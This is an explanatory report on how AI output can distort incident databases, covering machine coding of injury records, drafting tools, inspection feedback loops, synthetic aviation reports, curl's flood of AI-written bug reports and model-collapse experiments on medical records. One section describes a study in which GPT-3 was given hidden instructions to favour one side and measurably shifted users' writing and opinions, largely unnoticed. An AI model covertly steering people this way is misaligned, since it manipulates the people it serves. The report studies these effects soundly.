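### Machine codes as training labels

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which surveys employers about workplace injuries, now uses software to code most of the descriptions it receives. It receives more than 200,000 descriptions of injuries and illnesses a year, according to Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*. In a typical one, a sanitation worker slipped on a wet gym floor and broke an arm. The bureau tried software partly because two experts who coded the same descriptions agreed only about 70% of the time.

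According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*, software assigned none of the event codes in the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses in 2015, 73% in 2019 and 95% in 2021. The share dipped to 66% in 2020, when the Bureau had no unique code for COVID-19, and to 81% in 2023, when it introduced revised injury categories. The missing code and the revised categories may have left more cases for people to code.

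A loop can develop from machine coding in four steps:

1. People code a set of reports, and a model learns from their codes.
2. The model codes most of the new reports.
3. The agency adds the model's codes to the database.
4. The next model trains on the whole database and treats the earlier model's choices as correct answers.

This can distort the record even if the model makes the best possible guess every time. Suppose a database holds 3,000 narratives as ambiguous as the one from Monterey. Analysts coded 2,000 of them as human factors and 1,000 as equipment, and nothing in the text separates the two groups. A model that picks the likelier code will assign human factors to every new report like these. If 1,000 more arrive each year, and the model codes 800 while analysts code the rest in the same proportions as before, the share coded as human factors will rise from 67% to 83% in five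 years, even though nothing about flying has changed.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, describe the same effect with photographs of health workers who could be either doctors or nurses. They point out that a model could keep each label's share stable by choosing labels at random in their original proportions. In the Monterey example, it would code a random two-thirds of the ambiguous reports as human factors. But it would match the analysts on only 56% of those reports, compared with 67% for a model that always picks the likelier code. An agency may therefore have to choose between better codes for single reports and better totals.

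Taori and Hashimoto also proved a limit on how far the codes can drift:

drift ≤ δ × (m + k) / m

Here m is the number of new reports that people code in each round, k is the number that the model codes, and δ is the largest possible difference between a model's output and the data it learned from. If δ is 2 percentage points and people code a fifth of the new reports, the drift cannot exceed 10 points. This limit assumes that δ does not grow as data accumulate. The limit is of little use when δ is large, as in one of the paper's tests on photographs, where the share of people labelled as female rose from 70% in the original data to 97% after 16 rounds.

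The formula counts only codes that people assign independently. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has considered showing its human coders suggestions from software, and Kaplan (2021), in *Note to Reviewer*, sought approval for a study of the idea. If coders accepted half of the suggestions without checking them, a database in which people appeared to code 20% of reports would have independent codes for only 10%, and the limit on drift would double.

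An agency can avoid this loop by retraining only on codes that experts have checked. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) does this with its software for coding jobs and industries, as its *100 million and counting* explains. Outside developers may not have that option. The National Demolition Association's *OSHA Releases 2023 Injury and Illness Data with Standardized Codes* (2025) reports that the US workplace safety regulator has released injury data with standard codes applied to the narratives for the first time. Developers who train on such data need to know which codes came from software.

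In ASRS, automation could affect more than the codes. *The record is part of the task* (2026) notes that the analyst who assigns a report's primary problem also writes its synopsis. It also notes that analysts merge reports, edit narratives and choose which reports to analyse in detail. If NASA gave all these jobs to one model, the synopsis would probably support the code even when both were wrong. NASA also destroys the original reports, so nobody could redo the analysis from what the reporter wrote.

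### Help with writing reports

A drafting tool can influence a report before anyone codes it. The reporter types a few words, and the tool proposes a fuller account, a follow-up question or a category. The reporter accepts or edits the suggestion, and the database stores the result as the reporter's own account. A model trained on these accounts will make similar suggestions to later reporters.

A coding tool from NIOSH has some of these features, although it codes jobs and industries rather than incidents. As the user edits a job description, the tool updates its suggested codes. When the user clicks "OK", it copies both the codes and the edited description onto the form. A user can keep changing the description until the code looks right, so the description is no longer an independent check on the code.

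With incidents, the larger risk is what the reporter leaves out. Take the patient who received a blood thinner twice. Suppose the emergency nurse uses a drafting tool that was trained mostly on reports that blame poor handovers. The tool prompts the nurse to say whether they mentioned the dose by phone, and the nurse truthfully answers no. It includes no prompt about whether the ward could see the emergency department's records or how many patients the nurse was looking after. The resulting report is accurate but omits the facts that pointed to incompatible computers and a heavy workload, and the next model is trained on one more example of a handover failure.

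A tool that asked reporters about factors they often leave out could improve reports, but it would also create a false trend. Suppose fatigue contributes to 30% of incidents and reporters mention it unprompted in a third of those cases, so it appears in 10% of reports. If a new tool asks everyone about fatigue and they answer honestly, the figure rises to 30%. An analyst who did not know about the new question could conclude that crews had become three times as likely to be tired.

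Drafting help also makes reporting quicker. If a tool cut the time needed to write an ASRS report from 30 minutes to five, pilots would probably report more of the minor events they now don't bother to report. The database would be more complete, but the average report would describe a less serious event, and flying might appear to have become safer.

### Advice about where to look

Safety agencies have more sites than inspectors, so tools like those the FAA has announced, which identify problem locations, can save a lot of effort. But if a tool relies on past records, and inspectors add records only for the places they visit, its recommendations affect the data it uses to make later ones.

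In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in software used to choose where police patrol. They modelled it with an urn of coloured balls. The same model can describe one inspector who covers two airports, A and B. The urn contains a red ball for each past record from A and a black ball for each from B. Each day the inspector draws a ball at random, visits the matching airport and puts the ball back. If the visit uncovers an incident, the inspector adds another ball of that colour.

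Suppose every visit to either airport has a 10% chance of uncovering an incident. A starts with 30 records and B with 10, perhaps because A's staff used to report more readily. At first the inspector goes to A three times as often and so tends to find three times as many incidents there, which seems to confirm the old records. In the long run, A's share of visits settles at a level that depends on chance. That level averages 75% and has a 95% probability of being between 61% and 87%. An inspector who chose the airport by tossing a coin would eventually find that the two were equally risky.

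The outcome is even more arbitrary when there are fewer records at the start. If each airport starts with one record, every final split of visits is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one airport will end up with at least three-quarters of them.

Now suppose the chance of finding an incident is 10% at A and 11% at B. Ensign and colleagues show that B will eventually get all the visits, whatever the starting records. Incidents found at B accumulate slightly faster, which leads to more visits to B and more incidents found there. A fair division would give A 48% of the visits, because it has 10 of every 21 incidents.

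The shift can take a very long time, however. If both airports start with 100 records, B's share would typically reach only about 60% after some 134,000 visits, which would take an inspector making one visit a day more than 350 years. Larger differences, more finds per visit and a tool that discards old records can all speed this up. In a simulation based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California, Ensign and colleagues assumed several finds a day and let old records expire. Within 1,000 days, the model was sending all the police to one of two neighbourhoods, although that neighbourhood had only 57% of the drug crime in the two combined.

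Reports from people on site reduce the drift because they arrive whether or not an inspector visits. The table applies Ensign and colleagues' formula to the same two airports, with chances of 10% and 11%, and assumes that unprompted reports reflect the true rates.

| Weight given to unprompted reports | A's long-run share of records and visits |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% |
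| 100% | 48% (the true share) |

Even a few unprompted reports prevent the inspector from abandoning A. But reporting rates often differ between sites. If staff at A reported incidents half as readily as staff at B, and the tool gave unprompted reports a weight of 50%, A's share would settle at about 30%. Ensign and colleagues also propose reweighting the inspector's finds to correct for the number of visits.

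Airport inspections are mainly meant to fix hazards, which the urn model leaves out. If each visit made the airport safer, the inspector would find fewer hazards there and gradually visit other airports instead. The model therefore fits hazards that inspectors can record but not quickly remove, such as a poor runway layout, better than hazards they can fix on the spot.

New data may not expose the mistake. Once inspectors visit only B, a model that predicts they will find incidents only at B is always right. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that its use produces, and they compare this to an echo chamber. They explain that repeated retraining can lead to a stable model if, among other conditions, the model's influence on the data is weak enough. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social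 Events* that predictions can match the outcomes they influence and still explain none of the variation in those outcomes. An agency therefore cannot judge such a tool only by whether inspectors find incidents where it sends them.

### Synthetic reports

A synthetic report is written by a model rather than by someone describing an event. Developers use synthetic reports because serious events are rare, and a model that has seen only a few examples of a category may fail to recognise it. They usually give a language model some real reports from the rare category and ask for more like them. Someone could later mistakenly count the synthetic reports as real events, or train a model on them without knowing they are synthetic.

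In *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025) used GPT-5 to write accident narratives for three rare categories of human factors, including known deviations from the rules. Each request included up to ten real narratives as examples. They wanted exactly 100 training examples in each of ten categories and used the synthetic narratives to fill the gaps. They gave each synthetic narrative an identifier beginning with "SYNTH-" and kept them all out of the test set, so the test measured performance on real accidents.

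That precaution works only while the identifiers stay attached. If someone copied the narratives and codes into another corpus without the identifiers, known deviations would seem as common as ordinary errors of skill. The balance that helps a classifier learn rare categories would then misrepresent how often pilots break the rules.

*An Efficient Dual-Agent Framework for Generating and Evaluating Synthetic Aviation Safety Reports* (Jing, Bhanpato and colleagues, July 2025) presents a system from Georgia Tech that produces synthetic reports with much less human checking. One copy of a small language model, Mistral-7B, writes reports in the style of ASRS, and a second copy grades them for technical accuracy, format and relevance to the requested categories. High-scoring feedback changes the first copy's settings, such as how much randomness it uses. Each part of the grade can range from 0.3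 to 0.7.

The researchers ran 150 rounds, 50 for each of three kinds of incident. Grades started between 0.30 and 0.36 and peaked at 0.57 to 0.63, depending on the kind of incident. The researchers did not test whether training on the reports helped a classifier. Their example of a good report, graded at about 0.57, describes an aircraft flying under visual flight rules at about 39,000 feet, although US rules normally require instrument flight above 18,000 feet. It also names an air traffic control sector that does not exist. The researchers noted the invented name but not the altitude, and praised the report's technical accuracy. A grader built on the same model that wrote the reports may well miss that model's mistakes.

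The system ran the two copies on separate graphics cards and produced 193 reports an hour. At that rate it could write about 139,000 in a 30-day month, more than 11 times as many as people sent to ASRS in June 2026. Nobody has proposed submitting the generated reports to NASA, but a researcher who merged them with real reports could easily end up with more invented events than real ones.

An FAA-funded companion project tries to reduce such errors. In *KG-Enhanced Synthetic Report Generation for Addressing Class Imbalance in Aviation Safety Data*, Jing, Bhanpato and colleagues (2025) connected a fine-tuned model to a database of aircraft facts, which improved details such as aircraft specifications. Correct specifications make the reports more believable, but they are not evidence that the events happen, or happen in the way described. If the real examples all come from crews who recovered,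 the synthetic reports will probably describe recoveries too.

*Augmenting an Incident Dataset with ChatGPT* (Ricketts, 2024) describes a retrieval system in which ChatGPT answers questions using 5,136 real ASRS reports about the Boeing 737. Despite the paper's title, Ricketts did not add synthetic reports to a dataset. When asked whether the aircraft had ever had a fuel leak, ChatGPT replied that it never had when working without the reports, and that it had leaked fuel "on two occasions" when working with them. The software had retrieved only two reports, and Ricketts notes that there were almost certainly more leaks.

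An engineer might still copy "two fuel leaks" from an answer like this into a safety assessment. Ricketts suggests that future versions of the system could search safety assessments as well as incident reports. The system could then retrieve its own answer as if it were an engineer's finding. Ricketts warns against relying too heavily on such tools and recommends that they show the sources of each answer. A reader who opened the two reports would see that they were only examples, but someone who read only the assessment would not.

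### When a loop improves the record

People often make predictions to influence what happens. Perdomo points out, for example, that people predict disease in order to cure it. Advice can also improve an incident database by leading people to events they had been missing.

Whether it does depends on which hazard gets the extra attention. In the earlier example, people reported 200 of hazard A's 1,000 incidents and 80 of hazard B's 4,000. A model that recommends looking harder for the hazard with the most reports will choose A, but one that also has an independent count of incidents could choose B.

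| Effect of the advice | Reports about A | Reports about B | A's share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 200 | 80 | 71% |
| People look for A and report 40% of its incidents | 400 | 80 | 83% |
| People look for B and report 10% of its incidents | 200 | 400 | 33% |

A's true share is 20%, so looking for A makes the database less representative, and looking for B makes it more representative. In both cases, people report more real events and can learn from the narratives.

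A later model could still mistake the extra reports for extra incidents, as it could after the safety campaign against hazard B. For example, if an AI system advised nurses to watch for fluid overload, the first months of better reporting would look like a sudden rise in cases.

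## Is there evidence that AI output already distorts records?

Software assigns most of the codes in the main US survey of workplace injuries, and nearly every security report that one software project now receives shows signs of AI help. Of the available evidence, these two working systems are the most like a real incident database, but neither shows that a later model learned something false from AI output. The evidence for that comes from experiments, whose conditions are less like those in an aviation authority or a hospital.

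| Evidence | Real incident reports? | Real AI use? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine coding of workplace injuries | Yes | Yes | Software assigns most codes and made fewer errors than staff in a test |
| AI-written reports of software flaws | Similar, but about flaws instead of events | Yes | The number of reports and the share that were genuine |
| People writing with a one-sided AI tool | No, posts about social media | In an experiment | Their wording and opinions |
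| Models trained on AI-written medical records | No, patient records | Simulated | Rare findings disappeared |

### Machine codes in injury records

The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives each injury up to six codes: the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event, the object or substance that caused the harm (the source) and any secondary source. In 2014, its software assigned 26% of the occupation codes and none of the others. In 2022, it assigned between 83% and 95% of each type of code. In 2023, when revised injury categories took effect, it assigned between 72% and 89%.

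A high share of machine codes does not make a record worse. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) compared a new version of the software with the Bureau's staff on 1,000 injuries from 2011. For the answer key, three regional experts coded each case from scratch, and national experts settled their disagreements.

| Type of code | Staff accuracy | Software accuracy | Staff F1, all codes weighted equally | Software F1, all codes weighted equally |
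|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68% | 79% | 46% | 56% |
| Nature of injury | 80% | 91% | 38% | 54% |
| Part of body | 84% | 92% | 62% | 73% |
| Event | 52% | 70% | 32% | 44% |
| Source | 63% | 76% | 41% | 52% |
| Secondary source | 79% | 85% | 18% | 26% |

In the last two columns, a rare code counts as much as a common one. Staff and software both did worse on that measure, but the software still beat the staff on every type of code. Overall, it made an estimated 39% fewer errors. Automation therefore doesn't always make the coding of rare categories worse.

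The software was more accurate than the people whose codes it had learned from. This is possible because mistakes that vary from coder to coder largely cancel out over 1.2 million examples, but the software would still repeat mistakes that most coders share.

More accurate codes can still create a false trend. If staff had often miscategorized a certain kind of accident, that kind would seem to become more common as the software took over the coding. Measure does not estimate the size of this effect.

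By 2017, machine-assigned codes were also being used as training data. The new version of the software learned from cases collected between 2011 and 2015, which included codes that earlier software had assigned and staff had reviewed. If each year contributed the same number of cases, software had assigned about 17% of the occupation codes, 11% of the nature codes and 8% of the body-part codes, but none of the event or source codes. These shares are small, and the software still did well against an answer key that experts had produced independently. Later versions could draw on years in which software did most of the coding.

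The Bureau of Labor Statistics has several human checks. The software estimates the probability that each code it assigns is right. If the estimate is above a threshold, the code goes into the database, and otherwise a person codes the case. The Bureau chooses the threshold that gives the best results on the expert-coded sample, as Measure explains in *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*. It also holds back some cases to keep reassessing the software. A computer checks completed forms for consistency, regional and national offices review them, and staff ask employers about apparent errors, as described in the Bureau's *Handbook of Methods*. According to the Department of Labor's *SI Use Case Inventory*, the coder lets staff concentrate on complex or uncertain cases.

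The held-back sample is the most important of these checks for the loop. If people coded only the uncertain cases, nobody would look closely at mistakes the software made with high confidence. A consistency check finds codes that contradict each other but would miss a wrong code that is plausible.

Outside users can get similar codes that have been checked less. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, publishes employers' individual injury reports. OSHA's *Injury Tracking Application (ITA) Case Detail Data Dictionary* (2026) explains that the Bureau's software codes the injuries and NIOSH's software codes the occupations. OSHA does not validate the occupation codes. According to the 2024 edition, OSHA had reviewed half of them, and a separate field marked which ones. The 2026 edition has no such field, but it still includes the software's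 estimate of how likely each occupation code is to be right.

The public data also have a documented distortion that comes from the coding rules rather than a model's mistakes. The Bureau supplies OSHA only with two-digit injury codes that have further subdivisions, which are 203 of the 289 in the manual. The field stays blank for injuries in the other 86 categories, so a model that counted injuries by code would find none in 30% of the categories, even where the narratives describe them clearly.

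### The flood of reports to curl

Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and its developers invite the public to report security flaws. A reported flaw may never have harmed anyone, but the process is otherwise much like incident reporting, in that outsiders write narratives and a few experts decide which to accept. The project also used to pay for valid reports through a bug bounty.

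Chatbots made it easy to write long, confident reports about flaws that did not exist. *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, by curl's lead developer, Stenberg, describes reports with invented function names and false alarms about common programming functions. Before curl's bug bounty closed, fewer than one report in twenty was genuine.

In January 2026 the curl project received seven bug bounty reports within 16 hours. It had received 20 since the start of the year, and none described a real vulnerability, though some identified ordinary bugs, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of that month. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems.

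According to LWN, Stenberg had tried milder remedies first. He added a question to the form asking whether the reporter had used AI. People answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. Banning reporters did little because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

The reports then improved. In March 2026 curl returned to HackerOne, a platform for security reports, and the number of reports doubled, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of a post by Stenberg. About 15% to 16% now described real vulnerabilities, and nearly all showed signs of AI help. Curl may publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, which would be a record. Developers of dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, described the same trend in a poll. Even before this, more than a hundred AI-assisted reports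 had led to corrections, according to an estimate quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

The curl case shows how quickly AI can change the probability that a flaw is reported. If the number of reports doubles and the genuine share triples, confirmed vulnerabilities rise sixfold, even if the program contains no more flaws than before. The extra reports probably make curl's users safer, because developers can fix reported flaws.

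Most of the bad reports wasted the time of curl's developers but didn't enter the record of confirmed vulnerabilities, because the developers could check each claim against the program's code. NASA can't check a pilot's account of a minor event this way, so an invented report might be more likely to get into ASRS. But ASRS doesn't pay for reports, which removes the financial motive that curl's developers blamed, and its analysts can phone the reporter.

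### AI text in aviation, hospital and drug-safety reports

None of the evidence in this section directly measures how much of the text in aviation, hospital or drug-safety reports is AI-written. The share may be large or very small.

The nearest figures measure hospitals' adoption of AI rather than distortion of records. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 31.5% of US hospitals had introduced generative AI into clinical work and another 24.7% planned to do so soon. A hospital that uses AI for one kind of letter counts as much in these figures as one that uses it for every note. A tool that drafts clinical notes may also have no connection to the incident reporting form.

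In one documented case of AI editing, OSHA uses AI and some manual review to remove identifying details from injury narratives before publishing them. This usually removes only part of the text, but sometimes a whole field. The names of the processed fields start with "New_". The cuts protect workers' privacy and add no invented events, but a model trained on the public narratives still learns from text that another AI has cut.

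### Do writing tools change what people write?

There is better evidence on how drafting tools influence their users. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest received suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model, which had been given hidden instructions to favour one side of the argument. Independent judges then rated the opinion in each sentence.

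People whose tool praised social media were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that it was good. The tool that criticized social media had an equally strong effect in the other direction. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without a tool's help and took only 11.5% entirely from it. The effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still significant among those who took four to six minutes.

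Participants' stated opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who used the tool that favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. Most people did not notice the tool's bias. Its suggestions seemed unbalanced to only 10% of those who already agreed with it and 30% of those who disagreed.

These results apply only partly to safety reports. A nurse who gave a dose at 20:00 is unlikely to write a different time because a tool suggests one. A tool could more easily influence what the nurse writes about the cause of a double dose, because the nurse has to judge whether the handover or the computer system mattered more. But a nurse has more at stake than people who earned $1.50 for an online task.

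The researchers also made the bias unusually strong: 86% of the full sentences the tool suggested supported the intended side. A tool trained on ordinary incident reports would probably be less one-sided and influence each reporter less. Even a small effect could matter if thousands of reporters used the same tool, because it would push them all in the same direction.

Suggestions may also make narratives less detailed. Jakesch and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who wrote with suggestions produced shorter, more predictable texts. An unusual detail, such as the drone pilot's broken link, may be the most useful part of a report for a safety analyst.

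### The experiment on medical records

In January 2026, He and colleagues published an experiment on what happens when medical models learn from other models' output. They trained a model on real records, then trained the next model only on synthetic records that the first had produced, and repeated this for four rounds. Each round started from the same general model, so any deterioration came from the data and not from accumulated training. They analysed more than 800,000 synthetic items in total.

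| Real data at the start | Measure | At the start | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216,307 chest X-ray reports | Different words used | 12,078 | About 200 |
| 790 notes from several specialties | Different medical terms | 656 | 222 |
| 1,000 glaucoma records | Terms for types of glaucoma | – | Down 79% |
| 9,464 discharge summaries | Practical instructions per 1,000 words | 7.89 | 1.18 |
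| 9,781 X-rays with reports | Share of reports that were unique | 96.2% | 0.9% |
| 5,534 X-ray images | Share that appeared to show men | 53% | 70% |

Rare findings disappeared from the synthetic X-ray reports. After four rounds, no report in the researchers' sample mentioned a mass, a nodule or a fracture, though the reports still mentioned common findings such as pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts.

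Some ordinary quality measures failed to detect the problem. In the glaucoma test, the number of different words rose from 11,195 to 37,456 because the model added irrelevant ones. A developer who monitored only vocabulary size would have thought the model was improving while it lost the terms doctors use to choose a treatment.

The most worrying result came from a model that wrote X-ray reports. It got worse over successive rounds of training, even though every round used the same real images and only the reports it learned from changed. The rate of false reassurance, in which a report mentions no acute findings although the X-ray shows a critical one, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Detection of fluid around the lungs fell from 83% to almost zero.

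Some of the published figures conflict. In one passage, detection of collapsed lungs falls from 82% to 30%, but in another the model reports them in 95% of all X-rays. According to the paper, 95% of the final reports also called the X-ray normal. If so, nearly every patient with a critical finding should have received false reassurance, unless such patients were very rare. The 40% figure for false reassurance may therefore be a share of all reports, not of patients with critical findings. The discussion also describes female patients as effectively erased, which overstates the result for images, since 31% of the final images still appeared to show women.

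Two physicians then edited 100 synthetic discharge summaries, four for each of 25 patients, until they were acceptable. They did not know which model had produced each one. They changed 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries and 65% from the next model. For the last two models, they changed an average of 88% and kept less than 22% of the original text.

The first figure matters as much as the last, because a tool that needs more than half its text rewritten before any contamination is already poor, and few hospitals would keep using it. He et al. also conclude that human review fails in practice because busy doctors miss problems in fluent text. Their evaluation doesn't support this, because the physicians noticed and corrected the deterioration, though they were working in a study rather than on a crowded ward.

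Each model learned from the previous model's unedited output rather than the corrected summaries, so the experiment did not test whether human checking can stop errors from passing from one model to the next. A hospital would most need to know whether it can, because its doctors are supposed to review AI drafts before they enter the record.

The setup differs from hospital practice in other ways too. Synthetic records replaced all the real ones in every round, whereas a hospital's records would contain a mixture for many years. He and colleagues acknowledge that real contamination may be more gradual. In the main test on X-ray reports, the model began with the word "Findings" and made up the rest, while real drafting tools work from a conversation, an image or a chart. The tests with discharge summaries and X-ray images were closer to real use, and their results also deteriorated.

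Most of the models were small and old. The main text tests used GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and the glaucoma test used Qwen3-8B, which is about 65 times larger but still small by the standards of late 2026. The GPT-2 settings also favoured common wording, because the software chose each piece of text from the 50 most likely options and gave extra weight to the most likely of those. Some rare terms would therefore have disappeared in every round even if the model had learned the data perfectly. Developers of real products often use similar settings, so this part of the experiment is less artificial than the complete replacement of real records.

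Contamination of patient records could indirectly affect incident research, even though these records are not incident reports. If AI drafts left rare complications out of patients' charts, chart reviews like those by HHS OIG would miss them, and hospitals would seem to report a larger share of harm than they do.

### Does keeping the original data prevent collapse?

Researchers call this kind of deterioration model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues made it widely known in 2024 with experiments that trained successive models on their predecessors' output. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

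Rare events are the most likely to disappear when AI-written reports replace the originals. Suppose 2 of 5,000 reports describe a rare failure. A model learns the correct frequency and writes 5,000 new reports, which replace the old ones. On average, two of the new reports will describe the failure, but there is a 14% chance that none will. If that happens, the next model has no example to learn from. After four rounds, there is a 47% chance that the failure has vanished from the reports. A failure that began with 20 reports would have less than a 0.1% chance of vanishing over the same four rounds.

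*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that this outcome depends on discarding the original data. If developers keep the real data and add synthetic data to it, the model's errors stay bounded. In the example, the two real reports would stay in the training data however many synthetic reports developers added.

He and colleagues tested a related remedy by including some real X-ray reports in each round. They measured perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely options for the next piece of text. The original model, trained only on real reports, scored about 5.4.

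| Real reports in each round | Perplexity on real reports after four rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 211.5 |
| 25% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 6.8 |
| 75% | 6.2 |

The researchers suggest that at least 50% to 75% real data may be necessary, but on this measure the first 25% brought most of the benefit. Using up to five times as much synthetic data and no real data made the perplexity worse, at 346.6. Real data helped the model's own writing much less. With 25% real data, its reports contained only 43 different words, or 93 when the researchers also filtered the training data for quality. A model trained on some real reports may therefore read new reports well but still write repetitive ones.

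Later research has qualified this reassurance. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone, even if it does not collapse. It describes a safer approach in which developers add only the newest model's output to the real data and keep the synthetic share small. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* cites work in which adding new real data in each round prevented collapse.

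Incident databases usually keep old reports, and people continue to file new ones, so they are closer to the safer conditions than the medical experiment was. A model trained on a database like ASRS therefore seems unlikely to collapse completely, unless a developer discards the older reports or a tool comes to write most of the new ones.

But a database can become misleading without model collapse. The experiments in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* all generated synthetic data by random sampling, and the paper leaves open what happens if a model always gives its most likely answer. A tool that codes reports normally does that, which is why a larger share of ambiguous reports like the one from Monterey were coded as human factors, even though the database kept every original code.

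## How can missing reports be corrected for and the record kept clean?

An agency that runs an incident database has to estimate how many events nobody reported and keep model output from mixing unnoticed with what people wrote. Statistical methods can help with the missing events, but each needs an assumption or information that the reports don't contain. Protecting the record mostly requires careful bookkeeping.

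### Counting with two overlapping lists

Safety analysts can estimate the total number of incidents, including unreported ones, by taking two lists of incidents and checking how many appear on both. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and check how many animals in a second catch have marks.

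Suppose a hospital's reporting system lists 60 medication errors in a month and the pharmacy's own log lists 40, with 12 errors on both lists. Together they contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different errors. The reporting system caught 12 of the 40 errors in the pharmacy log, or 30%. If it also caught 30% of all errors, its 60 errors imply a total of 200:

total ≈ (errors on list 1 × errors on list 2) / errors on both lists = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

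By this estimate, 112 errors are on neither list. Few errors are on both lists, so a common method gives a wide 95% interval for the total number of errors, about 140 to 320.

The calculation assumes that an error on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second list. In practice, obvious errors tend to end up on both. The hospital in this table has exactly the same lists but more than twice as many errors:

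| Kind of error | True number | Reporting system | Pharmacy log | Both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Subtle | 400 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| All | 440 | 60 | 40 | 12 |

An analyst who used only the bottom row would again estimate 200. An analyst who could separate the two kinds of error would estimate both totals correctly (20 × 20 / 10 = 40 and 40 × 20 / 2 = 400), but the larger estimate depends on only two errors that appear in both sources. If one of those two had been missing from the pharmacy log, the estimate for subtle errors would rise to 760.

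Dependence can also push the estimate up. If staff who write in the pharmacy log feel they have done their duty and skip the reporting system, the overlap shrinks. With 6 shared errors instead of 12 and lists of the same length, the estimate doubles to 400. Failing to recognise that two records describe the same event also inflates the estimate. This would be a problem around Reagan National, where reports in several systems may describe the same close calls. NASA can match reports more easily than outsiders can, because it sees them before it removes identifying details.

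Capture-recapture takes little work beyond matching entries across the two lists. But it cannot count errors that have no chance of appearing on either list, such as those whose effects everyone mistakes for the patient's illness.

### Giving each report a weight

The number of reports equals the number of incidents times the probability that an incident is reported, so dividing by that probability recovers the number of incidents. Inverse-probability weighting applies this division to each report. In the example of the two hazards, crews reported 20% of incidents of A and 2% of incidents of B, so each report about A counts as 5 incidents and each report about B as 50. The 200 reports about A then represent 1,000 incidents, and the 80 reports about B represent 4,000. A developer can use the same weights in training, so that a report about B influences the model ten times as much as a report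 about A.

The probabilities are hard to find. The best source is a chart review or a set of radar tracks from the same place and period. Capture-recapture can also provide an estimate (60 / 200 = 30% for the hospital's reporting system, if the lists are independent). A study from elsewhere is a weaker source because reporting rates differ so much between hospitals. NASA could calculate exactly what share of reports receives a full analysis, since it selects them. If it published that share for each kind of event, outsiders could correct for the selection, though not for events that crews failed to notice or report.

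Large weights magnify mistakes. If crews report 1% of B's incidents rather than 2%, the true total is 8,000, not 4,000. A single duplicate report about B adds 50 nonexistent incidents to the estimate. Weighting also can't restore a hazard with no reports, such as the fluid overload that staff never reported in the 2012 hospital inspection, because any weight multiplied by zero is zero.

Weighting also corrects only for the number of missing reports, not their content. If only nurses reported a hazard, weighting makes each of their reports count for more, but the doctors' view is still missing.

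The method works better for inspections, where the agency knows the probabilities because it chose them. Suppose a tool sends an inspector to airport A on 75% of days and to airport B on 25%, and the inspector finds 30 incidents at A and 10 at B. Dividing each total by that airport's share of visits gives 30 / 0.75 = 40 and 10 / 0.25 = 40. The airports look equally risky, so these figures don't justify continuing to favour A. This is essentially the correction that Ensign and colleagues proposed for their model of runaway policing. It fails if an airport gets no visits, so an agency would have to reserve some visits for sites chosen at random. If the tool works, those visits will find fewer problems than the ones it recommends.

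### Finding sites that report too little

In a clinical trial, each hospital or clinic that treats patients must tell the sponsor about every adverse event, whether or not the drug caused it. Some sites report too few. Barmaz and Ménard (2021), in *Bayesian Modeling for the Detection of Adverse Events Underreporting in Clinical Trials*, describe a model that they built at the drug company Roche to identify such sites. It has two levels:

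events reported for a patient at site i ~ Poisson(λᵢ)

λᵢ ~ Gamma(μ, σ)

Here λᵢ is the average number of events that site i reports per patient, and the Poisson distribution describes how much the counts for individual patients vary around that average by chance. The Gamma distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, describes how the averages vary between sites. The model starts with vague assumptions about μ and σ and narrows them using the reports.

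Barmaz and Ménard demonstrated it on 468 patients at 125 sites, all from the control group of one cancer trial. For each site they calculated a "rate tail area", the probability that another site chosen at random from the same trial would report at a lower rate. A low value means the site reports suspiciously little.

| Site | Reports received | Estimated events per patient | Rate tail area |
|---|---|---|---|
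| 3030 | 3 events for 10 patients | 0.47 | 0.4% |
| 3046 | No events for 1 patient | 1.60 | 3.5% |
| 3002 | 23 events for 8 patients | 3.05 | 8.0% |

Site 3046 reported nothing, yet it looks less suspicious than site 3030 because it had only one patient. With so little evidence, the model's estimate depends more on what is normal at the other sites. An earlier Roche model predicted the events at each visit and added them up. Its totals were systematically too high or too low for some sites, especially in long trials.

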